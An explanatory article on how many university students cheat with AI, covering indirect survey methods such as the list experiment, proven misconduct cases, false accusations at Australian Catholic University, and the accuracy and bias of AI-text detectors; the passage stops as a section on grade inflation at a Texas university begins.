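Suppose that ten students in a class of 100 paste AI text into their essays, but everybody believes that fifty do. A student who would rather write her own essay expects to compete with fifty polished ones, so she uses AI too. Nineteen others reason the same way, and now thirty students paste AI text, which is closer to the number everybody believed. Most of the class might have preferred that nobody used AI, but no student can bring that about by abstaining alone, a situation economists call a rat race.

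The best experimental evidence for such a race comes from parents, not students. Imas and four colleagues asked more than 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI tool for their child. *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that the amount rose by more than 60% when the share of the child's peers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Parents who were told about possible long-term harm became more pessimistic about AI's effect on cognitive skills and more willing to ban it for everyone, but would still pay almost as much for it.

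The evidence on students is less conclusive. One student in *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* felt able to use AI after somebody at the same table said, "It's fine, I'm just gonna use it". At Middlebury, groups of students who use AI more also think their peers use it more. Their beliefs may have encouraged them to use it, but heavy users may also assume that others are like them. The 39% who told the Dartmouth researchers that they have to use AI because of their peers may be describing real pressure or making an excuse.

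### Does correcting the belief help?

Dartmouth advises universities to tell students what their peers report, along with clear guidance on acceptable use, and suggests that this "may alleviate the pressure" to keep up. Dartmouth has not tested the idea, but American colleges that worried about binge drinking tried something similar when they publicised figures showing that most students drink in moderation. Some public health officials say that heavy drinking then declined, according to The Hechinger Report, although a decline could have other causes.

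Experiments provide firmer support. Most Saudi men privately believe that women should be allowed to work outside the home but think other men disagree. BFI describes a study in which men who learned what other men believed became more open to women working outside the home. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports that American adults greatly underestimate how many others act to protect the climate, and that correcting this mistake made them more willing to act.

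In both experiments people learned that a behaviour they already approved of was more common than they thought. Students would have to learn that a behaviour they feel forced into is rarer than they thought, and a student who is tempted to cheat may find that news less welcome, or disbelieve it. The reassuring figure also comes from self-reports, a problem shared by the campaigns against drinking. If the true share of students who paste AI text is nearer 24% than 8%, a university that publishes the 8% would mislead the honest students it hopes to reassure. It would do better to publish an estimate from indirect questions, and to tell a randomly chosen half of its students first so that it could compare how the two halves behave afterwards.

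## The survey of 95,000 American students: how many cheat with AI

The largest survey of how undergraduates use AI included indirect questions about cheating. More than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities took part in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, René Kizilcec of Cornell University and a co-author published the results in the journal *Science* on 21 May 2026, as *Generative AI Use and Misuse Call for Assessment Reform in Higher Education*.

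About two-thirds of the students had used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least once a month, according to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, including 26% of daily users and 7% of monthly users. That 9% is about 6% of all students, far below the 50% of American students who told the Dartmouth researchers that their peers paste AI text into assignments.

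All 20 universities belong to a consortium that surveys its students jointly, and Chirikov describes them as selective. Their students need very high grades to get internships or places at graduate school, and high fees push them to finish quickly. Chirikov thinks this pressure, combined with tools that can produce in half an hour what used to take all night, leads students to cheat. Cheating may be more or less common at community colleges and less selective universities.

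Students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) cheated with AI more than STEM students did. This may be because they write more essays, which chatbots do well. In the UK, a breakdown of answers to a direct question in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) implies that about 11% of students outside science admitted cheating with AI, compared with 7% in science. Only 65 students in total admitted it, so the difference could be due to chance. Nguyen and Goto estimated that 38% of information technology students at a Vietnamese university had cheated with ChatGPT, which was not significantly different from the rate in other subjects.

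Women, students from low-income families and students from underrepresented racial groups were less likely to use AI. Chirikov considers this more important than the cheating, because employers want graduates who have worked with AI, and richer students can pay for better tools and more practice. Using AI less often does not necessarily mean that these groups cheat less. In Vietnam, though, Nguyen and Goto estimated that 35% of men had cheated with ChatGPT, compared with about 10% of women.

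### How to count cheats without a confession

Chirikov described the technique only as "an indirect survey method." Nguyen and Goto in Vietnam and Newton in the UK used the list experiment, in which students say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones.

The harmless statements on the list cancel out when researchers compare two groups. Suppose they split 200 students at random into two groups of 100 and ask each student only how many statements they agree with. Both groups see the same four, about wearing glasses, having a part-time job, having a brother and liking winter best. If 50, 30, 45 and 10 students in the first group agree with them, that group's answers add up to 135. Because the split was random, these statements should add about 135 to the second group's total too. If the second group also sees "I have used AI to cheat" and its answers add up to 150,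 the extra 15 must come from that statement, so about 15% of the group have cheated. A student who answered "2" may wear glasses and have a brother, or have a brother and have cheated, and the researchers cannot tell which.

Nguyen and Goto's real figures work in the same way. In May 2023, 457 students saw four statements, such as "You intend to attend summer courses this summer", and agreed with 1.821 of them on average. Another 467 students saw the same four statements plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT, and agreed with 2.058 on average. The difference of 0.237 means that about 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

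The survey also covered intentions to cheat in future, for which the indirect and direct methods gave almost the same result, 21.6% and 22.5%. Students were apparently willing to admit that they might cheat, but hid past cheating. Universities can punish students for cheating but not for considering it, so this pattern fits the idea that fear of consequences shapes answers to direct questions.

The method depends on students counting honestly, and on the sensitive statement not changing how they answer the harmless ones. It also fails to protect students for whom every statement is true, because giving the highest number reveals that they cheated. Newton, who used six harmless statements and one about cheating, solved this by merging the answers 0 and 7 into a single option. The format can also confuse people. In Newton's pilot, many students failed a test question in which only the fifth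 statement was true, because they answered 5 instead of 1.

The greatest drawback is imprecision. Each answer reflects the student's eyesight and siblings as well as their cheating, so researchers need many answers to measure the difference between the groups reliably. Newton's list experiment, with 1,256 participants, gave an estimate of 21.9% with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could be between 9% and 35%. The direct question gave 8.9%, at the edge of that range, so Newton's data alone are barely enough to show that students hid anything.

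Estimates for small subgroups are noisier. Nguyen and Goto put the cheating rate among women in their third and fourth years at about 33%, which was 43 percentage points higher than among women in their first two. This implies a rate of about −10% for the newer students, which is impossible and can only be noise. A list experiment like Newton's with 95,000 participants would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is a good reason to run one on that scale.

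### Why the 9% is probably too low

Indirect questions make it easier for students to report cheating they would rather not admit, but they don't capture cases where students broke a rule without realising it. Chirikov gives this as a reason to treat 9% as a conservative figure. Students can easily break a rule by accident because some lecturers allow AI even in exams while others ban it completely, search engines now show AI summaries above their results, and a grammar checker may be one click away from rewriting a whole essay.

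Newton's direct question allowed for this by offering a third answer besides yes and no. While 8.9% said they had used AI to cheat, another 9.4% chose "I used them but I don't know if it was cheating". In the same survey, 85% agreed they knew their university's rules on AI in assessments. Newton suspects this confidence is misplaced. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which reports research among British students, likewise concludes that many universities' AI policies do not work in practice.

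Newton also asked students to describe what they had done. One gave ChatGPT the set reading and asked it to write the essay, and called this cheating. Another had it rephrase an essay and said this was not cheating, although some universities would say it was. Others made the opposite mistake. One student asked AI questions when stuck on a problem, which many lecturers would welcome, but counted it as cheating. A dyslexic student who had AI turn research notes into a first draft, and then rewrote it, called this cheating "by technicality".

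Over-strict students like these raise the estimate of cheating, so the true figure could be below 9%. But 9% is more likely to be too low than too high, because in Newton's survey as many students were unsure whether they had cheated as admitted that they had.

Newton's estimate of cheating among students who use AI is 26.4%, almost three times Chirikov's. Even allowing for the margin of error, the true figure is unlikely to be below 12%. The surveys took place within a few months of each other, so AI's progress cannot explain the difference. Newton recruited students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may differ from students at American research universities. Newton's statement also covered cheating on "any" assessment in the past twelve months, so a single lapse on a minor quiz would count.

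The American figure is also old. Chirikov says the survey already feels "from a past life", as the tools and the number of people using them have grown since spring 2024. Henricksen and Gallagher (2026), in *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, surveyed students at one university in spring 2026 and found that 84% used generative AI at least once a week. In Chirikov's survey, the share who used it at least once a month was less than half that.

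### Does using AI more often lead to cheating?

The figures do not show that frequent use of AI causes cheating, as Chirikov acknowledges. If it does, the growth in use since 2024 should have pushed the cheating rate up towards the 26% found among daily users.

The survey's cheating rates of 26% among daily AI users and 7% among monthly users could arise even if AI led no student to cheat, because students who would cheat anyway may be more likely to use AI daily. For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI users use it daily and 800 monthly, and that 108 of them would cheat whatever tools they had. If 52 of those 108 are daily users and 56 are monthly users, the cheating rates are 26% and 7%.

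There are good reasons to expect frequent AI users to cheat more. Cheating can cause frequent use, as when a student has a chatbot write every assignment. An overworked student may turn to AI more often for honest help and also be more tempted to hand in its work. Use may also lead to cheating, if a student who starts by asking for explanations finds the answers good and moves on to asking for paragraphs. Researchers could test this by following the same students for several terms to see whether those who start using AI more then begin to cheat. An even more convincing test would give a randomly chosen half of the students free access to a better tool.

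The *Science* paper calls for departments to find assessments that students cannot fake with AI. Supervised exams are the obvious choice, but Chirikov warns that they test only the skills a student can show in a few hours, while much of what a research university teaches requires working on a problem for weeks. Chirikov does not recommend banning AI, because students would go on using it and it helps some of them ask questions they would be embarrassed to put to a lecturer.

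### Newer figures from the UK

In 2025, Stephen Gow, Sam Illingworth and two colleagues at or connected with Edinburgh Napier University carried out the largest British survey on the subject, polling students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026), the survey had more than 6,000 respondents, and 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% said they used it "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew it was forbidden.

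The survey found that most students are honest, but a third of AI users did not say they would obey an instruction not to use it. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026) previewed the results in April, reporting that more than 10% of students used AI for all or most assessments even if told not to, and that a further 20% sometimes did. Together these also make roughly a third. However, the April figure for the most frequent rule-breakers is about twice the July one. The choice of denominator does not explain the gap, since habitual users should be more likely than other students to break the rules. The July figure is probably better because it comes from the full paper.

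The researchers adapted their questionnaire from the Australian survey of 2024, in which about 40% of students admitted to using AI in assessments when they were not supposed to. The Australian and British results are fairly close, and both are far above the American 9%, even though students had less reason to be honest when asked directly. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. A student may admit to having used AI against instructions, perhaps to check the grammar of an essay, without describing it as cheating.

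In a YouGov poll from summer 2025, one in seven of 1,027 British undergraduates said they had submitted work partly or entirely made by AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025). HEPI's figure for AI-generated text in assessed work was similar, at 12% in December 2025. Neither figure is a cheating rate, and YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI?* calls the behaviour only "potentially cheating".

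| Survey | Students | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnam, May 2023 | Cheated with ChatGPT (indirect question) | 24% of all |
| Chirikov and colleagues | US, spring 2024 | Cheated with AI (indirect question) | At least 9% of AI users |
| Newton | UK, August 2024 | Cheated with AI in the past year (indirect question) | 22% of all, 26% of AI users |
| YouGov | UK, summer 2025 | Submitted work partly or entirely made by AI (direct question) | 14% of all |
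| Gow and Illingworth, with colleagues | UK, 2025 | Did not say they would obey a ban on AI (direct question) | 33% of those using AI to study |

About a third of the students in the Edinburgh Napier survey do not use AI for their studies, so the 33% in the last row is about 22% of all students surveyed. This matches Newton's estimate, but Newton's margin of error is so wide that the match may be a coincidence.

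### The cases that universities prove

Universities prove far fewer cases of cheating with AI than students admit to. *The Guardian* sent freedom of information requests to 155 British universities, and the 131 that replied had proved nearly 7,000 cases in the academic year 2023–24, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). That was 5.1 cases for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The Boar's *Thousands of students caught using AI amid mounting academic integrity epidemic* (2025) gives an estimate of about 7.5 per 1,000 by the end of 2025.

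Newton's survey covered the same academic year. If 21.9% of students cheated with AI, universities proved a case against about one in 43 of them. If only the 8.9% who admitted it directly had cheated, the figure would be about one in 17. The comparison is rough because Newton surveyed only undergraduates beyond their first year, while the universities counted all their students, but adjusting for this is unlikely to close so large a gap.

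Some cases of AI misuse are missing from the figures because of how universities record misconduct. Elizabeth Greenberg reports on the technology news site Digit that the *Guardian* found 27% of the universities did not record AI misuse as a separate category. *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports that, in *Times Higher Education*'s own inquiry, the University of Southampton said it did not identify which proven cases involved AI, while Cardiff and Warwick left misconduct to their departments and had no central figures.

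Many more students are never caught, or the university cannot prove what they did. A lecturer who suspects plagiarism can compare the essay with its source, but AI text has no such source. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the procedures at all 140 British universities, found that they rely increasingly on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions. A student who denies cheating and can discuss the essay competently may well escape, so students who admit it when challenged are probably overrepresented among the proven cases.

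Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* reports two proven cases in 2023–24 and twelve in 2024–25, at a university with more than 20,000 students. One of the twelve students was expelled and another received only an informal reprimand. Twelve cases are about one for every 2,000 students, roughly a tenth of the national rate. A difference this large, like the sixfold rise in a single year, is more likely to reflect how universities record and pursue cases than how often their students cheat.

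### Did AI add to cheating or replace older kinds?

Greenberg reports that proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000 students over the five years the *Guardian* examined, while cases involving AI rose. Adding the 5.1 AI cases per 1,000 brings the total to 20.3, about what it was before. On this evidence, students who would once have copied from a website now ask a chatbot, and the amount of cheating has hardly changed.

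But cheating could rise while the number of proven cases stays the same. A misconduct panel can hear only so many cases a year, and if AI cases take longer to prove, staff have less time for the others. Students who switch from copying text to generating it with AI also become harder to catch. Some universities, such as Oxford, classify unauthorised AI use as plagiarism, which makes it harder to separate AI cases from plagiarism cases.

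Gow and Illingworth cite research from before ChatGPT which estimated that 10% to 15% of students had engaged in contract cheating, meaning that they got somebody else to do their assessed work. They note that their own figure for students who regularly use AI against instructions, just over 10%, is similar. This is reassuring only if the same kind of student does both. Contract cheating usually costs money and involves a stranger who could later report the customer, while a chatbot is free and private, so some students who were deterred by the price or the risk have presumably started to cheat. The estimate of contract cheating also leaves out copying from websites and classmates.

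Any rise in cheating since ChatGPT's release may continue an older trend. Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, surveyed teachers in the information technology department at Uppsala University in Sweden, most of whom believed that cheating was increasing. Their view agreed with the university's records of cheating investigations from 2004 to 2023, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT.

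AI has probably both replaced older forms of cheating and led more students to cheat. It has very likely replaced a good deal of copying, since a student who wants a ready-made essay no longer needs to find one, and it has made cheating easier for students who would not have paid for an essay. Nobody yet knows how large the second group is, because measuring it would take surveys from before and after 2022 that covered every kind of cheating with the same indirect questions.

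## The Australian Catholic University cases: false accusations and AI detectors

Universities prove only a small share of the cheating that students admit to, and they also accuse students who have not cheated. The best-documented false accusations were at Australian Catholic University (ACU). Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), that ACU's internal documents listed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024. About 90% of them concerned AI.

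Tania Broadley, ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She did not give the ABC a total, but said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 5,400 of 6,000 referrals were about AI, the other 600 could have led to at most 600 confirmed breaches. If AI accounted for an equal number, ACU confirmed no more than 1,200 cases. But dismissing a quarter of the referrals should have left about 4,500. Perhaps the 90% is too high, or ACU found many students it suspected of using AI guilty of something else, such as poor referencing. It may also have thrown out many cases without investigating them.

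ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. The 1,500 dismissed cases, a quarter of the 6,000, are not a reliable count, because some of those students may have used AI without leaving proof, and some innocent students may be among the confirmed breaches. Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (2026) says the ABC reported that thousands of students who had "done nothing wrong" were sanctioned. The ABC reported only that there were thousands of accusations and that many of the accused were innocent.

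For comparison, UNSW, a university in Sydney, counted 530 cases of AI misuse in 2024, up from 166 in 2023. Even if the true figure for ACU is half what the documents show, ACU referred students far more readily than UNSW did.

### What happened to the students

Madeleine, one of the students Bergin interviewed, was on her final nursing placement when ACU emailed her to say it suspected her of using AI. ACU took six months to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was one reason she missed out on a graduate job.

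A report highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. The student sent ACU dozens of pages of evidence and asked what evidence it had besides the report. ACU replied with an unhighlighted copy of the essay. Its integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had ended. Students who speak to a journalist have probably had worse experiences than most, but Broadley accepted that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been".

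The highlighting came from a detector made by Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism. In May 2023, ACU's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* (2023) told staff not to refer a student on the detector's evidence alone, and passed on Turnitin's warning that scores between 1% and 20% were less reliable. ACU's *Introducing SAMMS*, a guide to its new case system, said that from April 2024 the university would not accept such referrals. Broadley told the ABC that ACU dismissed them immediately, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that it had regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

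Both could be partly true, because the rule was easy to satisfy. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists other signs of AI that lecturers could cite. Some are strong, such as invented references, but others are weak, including repetitive material and an "absence of typographical errors". A lecturer could cite a Turnitin score and a lack of typing errors as two pieces of evidence against a student who had only proofread the essay.

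On 12 March 2025, ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) announced that the university would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March. The ABC reported that ACU had by then known of the problems for more than a year. Lecturers could still refer students on other evidence, and accusations continued. In September 2025, a student complained online of being accused of using AI to write a patient's heart rate, and asked how else to write it.

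### How a detector reaches its verdict

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gives every possible next word a probability. After "The patient's heart rate was", it might give "elevated" 20% and "turquoise" almost nothing. Chatbots tend to choose likely words more often than people do, so the simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in an essay is.

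*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measures predictability by entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of each word's probability across a text. A word with a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6, so predictable texts score low. Perplexity, a term common in discussions of detectors, is the same measure on a different scale. In a large collection of Czech texts, those written by people averaged 3.30 and those by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 2.14. These averages correspond to a probability of roughly 4% for a typical word in the human texts and 12% in the AI ones.

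However, some human writing is predictable too. Abstracts of Czech theses from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, much closer to GPT-4o than to the other human authors. Academic writing follows conventions, and a student who has learned them well will write sentences that a model can predict.

A second type of detector compares the probabilities that different models give the same text. A third type, called a classifier, learns which features separate thousands of texts labelled "human" or "AI". Classifiers can be very inaccurate on kinds of writing that were not in their training data. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple one mostly on newspapers and magazines. It was right about 99% of the time on similar texts, but it labelled as AI 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

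In a plagiarism case, the lecturer and student can both compare the essay with its source, and the student may be able to show that the passage is a quotation. AI text has no source to compare it with. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* lists users' inability to click through to such a comparison as one reason the university paused the detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that detectors cannot cite evidence, so nobody can cross-check their results.

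ACU could therefore send the paramedic student only the essay itself. The 84% was the share of the essay that Turnitin's software classed as AI-written, not the probability that the student had cheated. At some universities, accused students do not see even this figure. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* explains that students there can see neither the percentage nor the highlighting.

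### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors can miss AI texts as well as wrongly flag human ones. The share of AI texts they miss is called the false negative rate. Recent tests show that both this rate and the false positive rate vary enormously between products.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one based on the RoBERTa model. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram almost never misclassified longer texts, whether human or AI-written, and that GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts as AI-written. The free detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the study. The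 texts were reviews, blog posts, news articles, novels and CVs, not student essays.

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors in 2026 on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). Each missed at most 0.7% of texts an AI had written from a simple prompt, as The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports.

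Flagging 0 out of 495 does not mean the detector never makes mistakes. If its false positive rate were actually 0.6%, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 495. At a university that marks 100,000 essays a year, 0.6% would be 600 essays.

AI text was much harder to detect when the model had samples of an author's writing to imitate, and students can supply their own old essays. Jabarian and Imas also found that Originality.ai and GPTZero were vulnerable to "humanisers", programs that disguise AI text. Detectors are thus most accurate on students who don't try to disguise their use of AI.

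Neither test included Turnitin, the detector ACU used, so the tests show how well a good detector can perform but not how many of ACU's flags were wrong.

### Students writing in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese candidates for a language test and 88 essays by American schoolchildren. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese candidates' essays and 5.1% of the Americans' as AI-written. Liang and colleagues suggested that this happened because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences easier to predict.

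That finding comes from tests of detectors from the first months after ChatGPT's release, using fewer than 200 essays. Turnitin has since reported that its detector treats the two groups differently only in texts under 300 words, although this is the company's claim about its own product.

Al Ali and colleagues tested three detectors in Czech, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers. Essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers. Grammatical mistakes make text less predictable to a language model, and in Czech, which has complicated word endings, they outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. This result does not automatically apply to English. When the researchers applied their measure to the English essays from 2023, the second-language essays were still more predictable. More encouragingly for English,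 the detectors they tested in Czech worked well without relying on predictability.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares the originals of 135,389 academic texts by non-native English writers with versions corrected by a professional editor. Since the author and content are the same in both versions, any change in a detector's result must come from the language. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts.

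The table gives results for five of the 13 detectors on texts from 2018 to 2022. These texts almost certainly contain no chatbot writing, so every flag is an error.

| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

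Better English made MAGE less likely to flag an essay and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. Having an essay proofread could therefore raise or lower a student's risk of being accused, depending on which detector the university uses. All 13 detectors are free research tools, not commercial products. Park and colleagues also did not measure how much AI text each one catches, so a detector that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0%.

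Bias against international students was severe in some early detectors and probably persists in some free ones, but the newer evidence does not show it in every product. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it argues, citing "a substantial body of research", that detectors are biased against these students. International students may also receive more flags because they use AI more. In a YouGov survey of 10,330 students, 89% of those whose first language is not English used general AI tools for their studies, compared with 80% of native speakers. To find out whether its detector is biased, a university would have to test it on essays that its own international students wrote under supervision.

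### How many flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can lead to many false accusations, because students write most essays themselves. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector flags 85 of those 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags nine of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, so about one in ten of its 94 flags is wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 45 essays, which is more than a third of its 130 flags.

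| AI-written essays, of 1,000 | AI essays caught | False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 1% | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 85 | 5% | 45 | 35% |
| 20 | 17 | 1% | 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 40 | 1% | 9 | 18% |

In the third row, the detector is as accurate as in the first, but cheating is rare, so a larger share of its flags fall on innocent students. In the last row, more students have disguised their AI text, so the detector flags only half as many dishonest students but just as many honest ones.

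Nobody knows which row describes a real university. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of work submitted through its system at Australian institutions from October 2025 to April 2026 contained some AI text, and that 10% was more than 80% AI-written. The 10% figure matches the 100 essays in the example, but it comes from the detector, so it includes the detector's mistakes as well as work by students whose lecturers allowed AI.

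In the first row, a flag makes it about 90% likely that AI wrote the essay. That is more than enough for a university that decides cases on the balance of probabilities, which requires only that guilt be more likely than not. But if the university convicted on flags alone, it would punish nine innocent students for every 85 guilty ones. It needs a second piece of evidence that helps separate the innocent students from the guilty ones. An oral examination that cleared eight of the nine would leave one wrongful conviction. Looking for typing errors would help much less, because a careful writer whose polished prose sets off the detector is also likely to have corrected them.

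### What happens on appeal

The OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published six case summaries on AI in July 2025. In its casework note, it allows universities to use detectors but tells them to understand the software's limitations, weigh its results against other evidence and share the reports with the student. It says universities should also consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against disabled students or those with a different first language.

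In one case, an autistic student received a mark of zero after a panel concluded that AI had written large parts of an essay. The student had supplied plans and notes, and pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay which the university later accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. In another case, the university gave an international student an oral examination without first sharing its evidence. The student said the work was hard to remember so long after submitting it. The OIA upheld that complaint as well, partly because the examination had tested the student's knowledge of the subject but not how the student had written the assignment. An oral examination is a good second piece of evidence only if it takes place soon after submission and covers how the student produced the work.

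Invented references are stronger evidence, but they did not settle a third case. A postgraduate's flagged essay cited sources that did not exist. The student said the references were muddled, and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university could not show the OIA why it had rejected this explanation, and agreed to reconsider the case.

An American court reached a similar result in January 2026. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, had received zero for a history essay that Turnitin's detector scored as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. Adelphi's academic integrity officer confirmed the violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop.

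In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. The judge cited an email from the professor to Newby that undermined the accusation, and found that the integrity officer had ignored the results from the other two detectors and ruled on the appeal against his own decision. Adelphi had also broken its own code by not letting Newby bring an adviser of his choice.

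The judgment does not establish that detectors are unreliable, and the court even faulted Adelphi for ignoring the results of two of them. The OIA's decisions likewise concerned whether universities had followed a fair procedure and given reasons. A university that shares its evidence, listens to the student and explains its decision could probably still use a detector without losing such cases.

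### Keeping or dropping the detector

The case for detectors is stronger than it was in 2023. The best commercial products make few mistakes on longer texts, and universities can choose a stricter threshold if they want fewer false accusations and are willing to miss more AI text. Without a detector, the decision to accuse a student often rests on a lecturer's hunch. People find it hard to tell AI text from human writing, and may mistake an autistic student's style for a chatbot's. ACU's students continued to complain of accusations after the university turned its detector off. The University of Melbourne, which has kept Turnitin's tool, objects that much of the debate about error rates concerns other detectors.

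Part of the case against AI detectors is how universities use the results. Bergin (2025), in *Over a Dozen Universities Using AI to Catch AI in Cheating Cases*, found at least a dozen Australian universities using detectors. All of them said they never treated the result as sole evidence, which had been ACU's rule too. A former University of Melbourne student called Beth told the ABC that the university had twice offered her a lighter penalty if she stopped contesting an accusation. The first time, she accepted the loss of four marks because she was "too scared to argue further". The second time, she left her degree. The university would not comment on whether it encourages students to admit wrongdoing. If such offers are common, some confirmed cases involve innocent students who stopped contesting the accusation.

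Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Authority (TEQSA), lets universities use detectors but does not recommend relying on them alone. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. It advises universities to permit AI within limits, supervise assessments, or set work in which AI makes no difference to what students have to demonstrate. A 2026 edition adds that this advice is not meant to be prescriptive. Misconduct panels do not require certainty, so the lack of it does not rule out detectors as one piece of evidence. It is a stronger reason not to rely on them to protect the value of a degree, because students who disguise their AI text will go undetected.

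Some universities have decided against using AI detectors. The University of Cape Town announced in July 2025 that it would stop using them because they both flag honest work and miss AI text, according to Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025). In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a committee at Boise State University in the United States found too little benefit to justify adopting detectors or using their results as evidence of misconduct. The committee preferred to focus on better assignments and on talking to students about how they work.

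The evidence supports using AI detectors more narrowly than ACU did. It is reasonable to ask a student about an essay that a good detector has flagged, but the flag is a poor reason to withhold a nursing student's results for six months.

### How much students fear a false accusation

In a 2026 YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, 52% ranked a false accusation of cheating as one of their three greatest fears about AI. Women and international students were particularly worried about this. YouGov's question is more useful than the one behind HEPI's 42%, which did not separate fair accusations from false ones.

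The Australian survey was part of a global study commissioned by Studiosity, a company that sells study support to universities. Studiosity's *10,000 students tell university leaders 'we're caught in the crossfire'* (2026) reports that 77% of students worldwide who use AI feel anxious about a detector wrongly flagging them. Studiosity benefits if universities distrust both general chatbots and detectors, and its summary describes students' situation in very gloomy terms. The 77% includes students with any level of anxiety, so the 52% better indicates how many students are seriously worried.

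Being accused of misconduct seems to be as distressing as students fear. UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a 2026 study that compared 22 Australian students whom their universities had investigated with more than 1,000 who had never been investigated. The investigated group is very small and may include students who had cheated, whose anxiety could have come from guilt or the prospect of punishment.

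A student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once during a degree is higher than the detector's error rate for a single essay. If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 30 honest essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%. These figures assume that every essay carries the same risk. In practice, a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, as the autistic student in the OIA's case was, while most others may never be flagged. Students cannot easily find out which group they are in, since many never see their scores.

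## Grades at a Texas university after ChatGPT

Misconduct panels and detectors deal with one essay at a time and miss a great deal of AI use. But if many students get good marks for AI text, marks should rise across whole courses, even if the university catches no one. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, looked for such a rise at a large, selective public university in Texas. Chirikov also worked on the survey of 95,000 students, but the grade study does not depend on what students admit.

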